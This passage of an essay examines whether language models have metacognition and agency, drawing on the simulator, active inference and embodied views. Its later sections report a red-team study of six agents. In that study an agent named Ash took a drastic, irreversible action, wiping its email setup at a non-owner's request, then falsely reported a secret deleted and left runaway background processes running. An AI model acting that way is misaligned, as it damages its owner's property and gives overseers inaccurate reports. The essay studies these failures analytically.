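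The evidence for language models is similarly uneven. GPT-5 chose actions based on what they would make a character believe, at least when researchers told it to. A model's lower entropy on its own text shows that it can react to its own words, but not that it treats them as actions it has taken. The results are weakest for self-regulation, because most models made poor use of the option to hand a question to a teammate.

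### Playing every character

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, a writer known as Janus published the essay *Simulators*. *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that researchers had spent years debating which kind of future AI would be safest. One candidate was an oracle, which only answers questions. Janus argued that models like GPT were none of the kinds under debate.

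Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but are neither. A model trained to predict text can write a scheming courtier or a weather report. The courtier has goals, but the model need not share them. A comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* cites Janus's view that GPT roleplays but isn't a roleplayer, so there may be no agent behind the characters it writes.

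Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object before answering any questions, but a chatbot may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the conversation, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers.

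This view fits base models well, but it fits the post-trained Llama model less well, because that model seemed to lean towards a particular topic before it wrote its first word. This objection isn't decisive, since a strong general preference for one topic would look much like a commitment to it. The experiment with pirates is also harder to explain on the simulator view, because something evidently carried over from one character to another, though it may only have been a writing style.

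In their enaction view, G. and Lindsey accept most of this for base models. They argue that post-training then ties the model to one character, the assistant, so that it determines what the assistant says instead of only predicting it. If so, models should start to react to their own text during post-training, and react most strongly in the assistant's role. Both predictions held up in their experiments. But a model that was still only simulating the assistant could produce the same results, because post-training would have made it most familiar with that character's text.

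A better way to tell the views apart would be to have a model play a character who is bad at Ackerman's game. A model that only simulates should waste points as the character would, while one that treats its outputs as its own actions might sometimes make the winning move anyway.

### Feedback from one's own actions

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AI, thinks language models mainly lack fast feedback. He starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by changing the world. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he describes someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. Her hand is empty, so the prediction is wrong, but she can make it right by picking up the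 cup.

The theory has to explain why she doesn't just drop the expectation. Kulveit answers that evolution fixed some predictions, such as a normal body temperature. Someone who gets cold can't revise that prediction, so she puts on a sweater. Over a lifetime, people also learn expectations that serve the fixed ones, such as wearing a jacket outdoors in winter. Filan objects that looking at a picture of a cup shouldn't satisfy the prediction, so the theory needs to account for some difference between perception and action.

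Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply the theory to language models in *Predictive Minds*. A model only perceives while it is trained on existing text. Once people use it, its outputs affect the world, because users follow its plans and post its text online, but the model rarely learns from the results. To show why this matters, they imagine a person who sees the world only through the feeds from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which of the people on the screens is her. Knowing her own hair colour would help, but waving a hand and looking for the person who waves would work much better.

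Models could get this kind of feedback if their text ended up in the next model's training data, if developers fine-tuned them on conversations with users, or if they kept learning while in use. Kulveit and colleagues predict that faster feedback will make models more aware of themselves, and that models will begin to change the world to match their predictions.

The second prediction doesn't require a model to choose anything. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), Kulveit and Rose Hadshar imagine a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model is trained on those texts, which reinforces whatever produced the explanation. Training has then favoured an output because of its effects, even if no forward pass predicted them.

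Janus agreed with much of this in a reply to the essay and called predictors that never learn from the consequences of their own output "consequence-blind". Another commenter thought models already get enough feedback within a conversation, because they read their own words and can ask a user for information. By this argument, a model that finds an unlikely word in its text should steer back towards more likely text. That may be true, but likely text isn't always correct, as the self-correction blind spot shows.

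The Olmo 3 results partly support the prediction about self-awareness, since the entropy effect was largest after reinforcement learning. But the effect first appeared before Olmo had learned from anything it wrote, so feedback may strengthen a model's reaction to its own text without being necessary for it. Kulveit and colleagues also mean much more by self-awareness than this reaction, including learning how one's actions affect the world.

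### Predicting people who predict you

Another argument is that dealing with other people can require representing oneself. A woman who wants an old lamp may look at the chairs first, so that the dealer doesn't guess how much she would pay for it. She has to represent the dealer's impression of her and compare it with what she wants. Post-training may put similar pressure on language models, because raters have expectations of the chatbot as well as of the world. A model that predicts people well enough may therefore need to represent itself.

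On this self-predictor account, a model doesn't need a separate set of goals. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. For example, "I will open the window" can come true because believing it leads the speaker to move her arm. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. This definition leaves out ambitions that people don't expect to achieve, such as a new runner's hope of winning a marathon.

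A model makes a token more likely to appear by giving it a high probability. This is true of every token the model writes, whether it is a base model or an assistant, so this influence alone is too broad a test for action. Agency depends on whether the network represents the connection between its predictions and what happens next.

If modelling others leads to metacognition, models that are good at the first should be fairly good at the second. The gap Ackerman found between the two is evidence against this. However, his game isn't an ideal test, because the model seldom has to consider what another player thinks of it. The word game is closer to one, since the tailor has to work out which word the surgeon expects her to pick. Researchers could check whether models that do well at it are also better at recognising when they lack information.

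Even then, a model might succeed without monitoring itself. People have written a lot about what chatbots are like, and a model could use that writing to predict what others expect of it.

### What a bacterium has

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a much higher standard. They draw on embodied theories of mind, which hold that thinking grows out of the activity of a living body, and they require an autonomous agent to meet three conditions:

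- Individuality means that the agent produces or maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- Normativity means that its own needs determine what counts as success or failure for it.
- Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of its behaviour, and isn't just pushed around by its surroundings.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of these conditions for agency. It makes its own membrane, needs the sugar to stay alive, and steers towards it. A hospital patient, by contrast, benefits from a nurse's care, but the care isn't the patient's own action.

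Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions, because people maintain it and its goals come from outside. It partly fails the third, since it only responds to prompts. They concede that memory, tools and the ability to write its own plans make a model less passive, but they don't think these additions make it an agent.

Self-monitoring bears on agency through normativity, the requirement that an agent have standards of its own. Language models can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but Barandiaran and Almendros claim that they never notice these mistakes unprompted, and take this as a sign that models have no standards of their own. "Never" is too strong, because the reasoning models Tsui tested corrected most errors in their own replies without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that those models learned to check their work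 in training, so the standard still came from outside. But then no amount of self-correction could count as evidence of agency, and their argument would depend more on their definition of agency than on how models behave.

Their standard also has little to do with metacognition. A bacterium qualifies as an agent without judging what it knows, and a language model that could identify exactly when it needed help would still not qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether systems built on language models can at least operate as if they were agents.

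### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how such systems behave in practice. They set up six agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, a virtual computer, an email account, files that served as its memory, and access to a Discord group chat. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

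One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed and wrote that it would reply "silently via email only", but it also posted in a public Discord channel, revealing that there was a secret. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account. It asked her to confirm, and then wiped its email setup.

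Ash, an agent, reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had affected only Ash's own computer, and Ash's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. He also had to reinstall Ash's email.

Ash seems to have misjudged who could read the channel and what its owner would want. Before doing something drastic, it asked for confirmation from the person making the request, not the person whose property was at stake. Self-regulation therefore requires an agent to recognise whose decision it is, as well as to ask before acting.

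Another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages, which Discord had labelled with its user ID, for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare with its supposed twin's, and took about six minutes to clear up the confusion. Ash, which was following the conversation, correctly explained what had gone wrong but didn't intervene.

Ash also failed to act on problems it could identify in its own work. When a researcher asked it to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running.

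Shapira and colleagues describe these problems using a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it can also recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. They argue that their agents had a level 2 understanding but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own instructions.

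The agents sometimes did stop or ask. When a researcher told Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it stopped after about three minutes. The agents also often asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners wanted them to work independently. As in the Delegate Game, they had difficulty choosing when to stop or ask.

### What the study can't separate

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur, not to measure how often or isolate their causes. They mention poor theory of mind as one possible interpretation, but Ash may not have had clear information about who could read each channel, and its lack of a delete tool made the drastic option more attractive. Flux's confusion depended on how Discord labelled its messages. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, so the cases don't show how agents behave with ordinary users.

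Repeating the cases with one change at a time would help identify the causes. If Flux no longer imagined a twin when its messages carried the label "you", the original label would be the likely cause. If Ash could correctly say who reads the public channel but still posted there, the problem would be a failure to use what it knows about others.

The study also provides little evidence about Tiehen's prediction that models with a theory of mind would constantly lie to serve their goals. Ash's report about the password was false, but Ash may not have checked whether the email was still on the server. The report would be a lie only if Ash knew the email was still there.

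### Acting well with poor self-monitoring

Despite these failures, agents in the study sometimes completed difficult tasks with little help. One agent set up an email service by researching providers, finding suitable tools and working through a series of fixes over several hours.

This kind of task makes up for poor self-monitoring because the computer usually returns an error message when something goes wrong, so the agent doesn't have to suspect its own work. Chen and colleagues found that models were more likely to reject a false claim when it appeared outside their own reasoning. An error message comes from outside and also signals that there is a problem. A programming agent that tests its code after every change benefits in the same way.

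Outside checks can make an agent much more reliable over a long task, even if its self-monitoring doesn't improve. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a system that is 98% accurate at each part of a cake recipe could still ruin the cake. If a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, the agent would succeed 36% of the time. If checks caught nine out of ten mistakes and the agent fixed them, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

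But some mistakes don't trigger an error message. Ash got no signal that it had revealed the secret's existence to the wrong people, or that its owner would object to losing the email setup. The reset even appeared to work. To avoid these mistakes, Ash would have had to stop and ask itself who could see the post, whether the email was really gone and whose permission it needed. An agent's success at programming, where it can run tests, is therefore weak evidence that it will handle a secret well.
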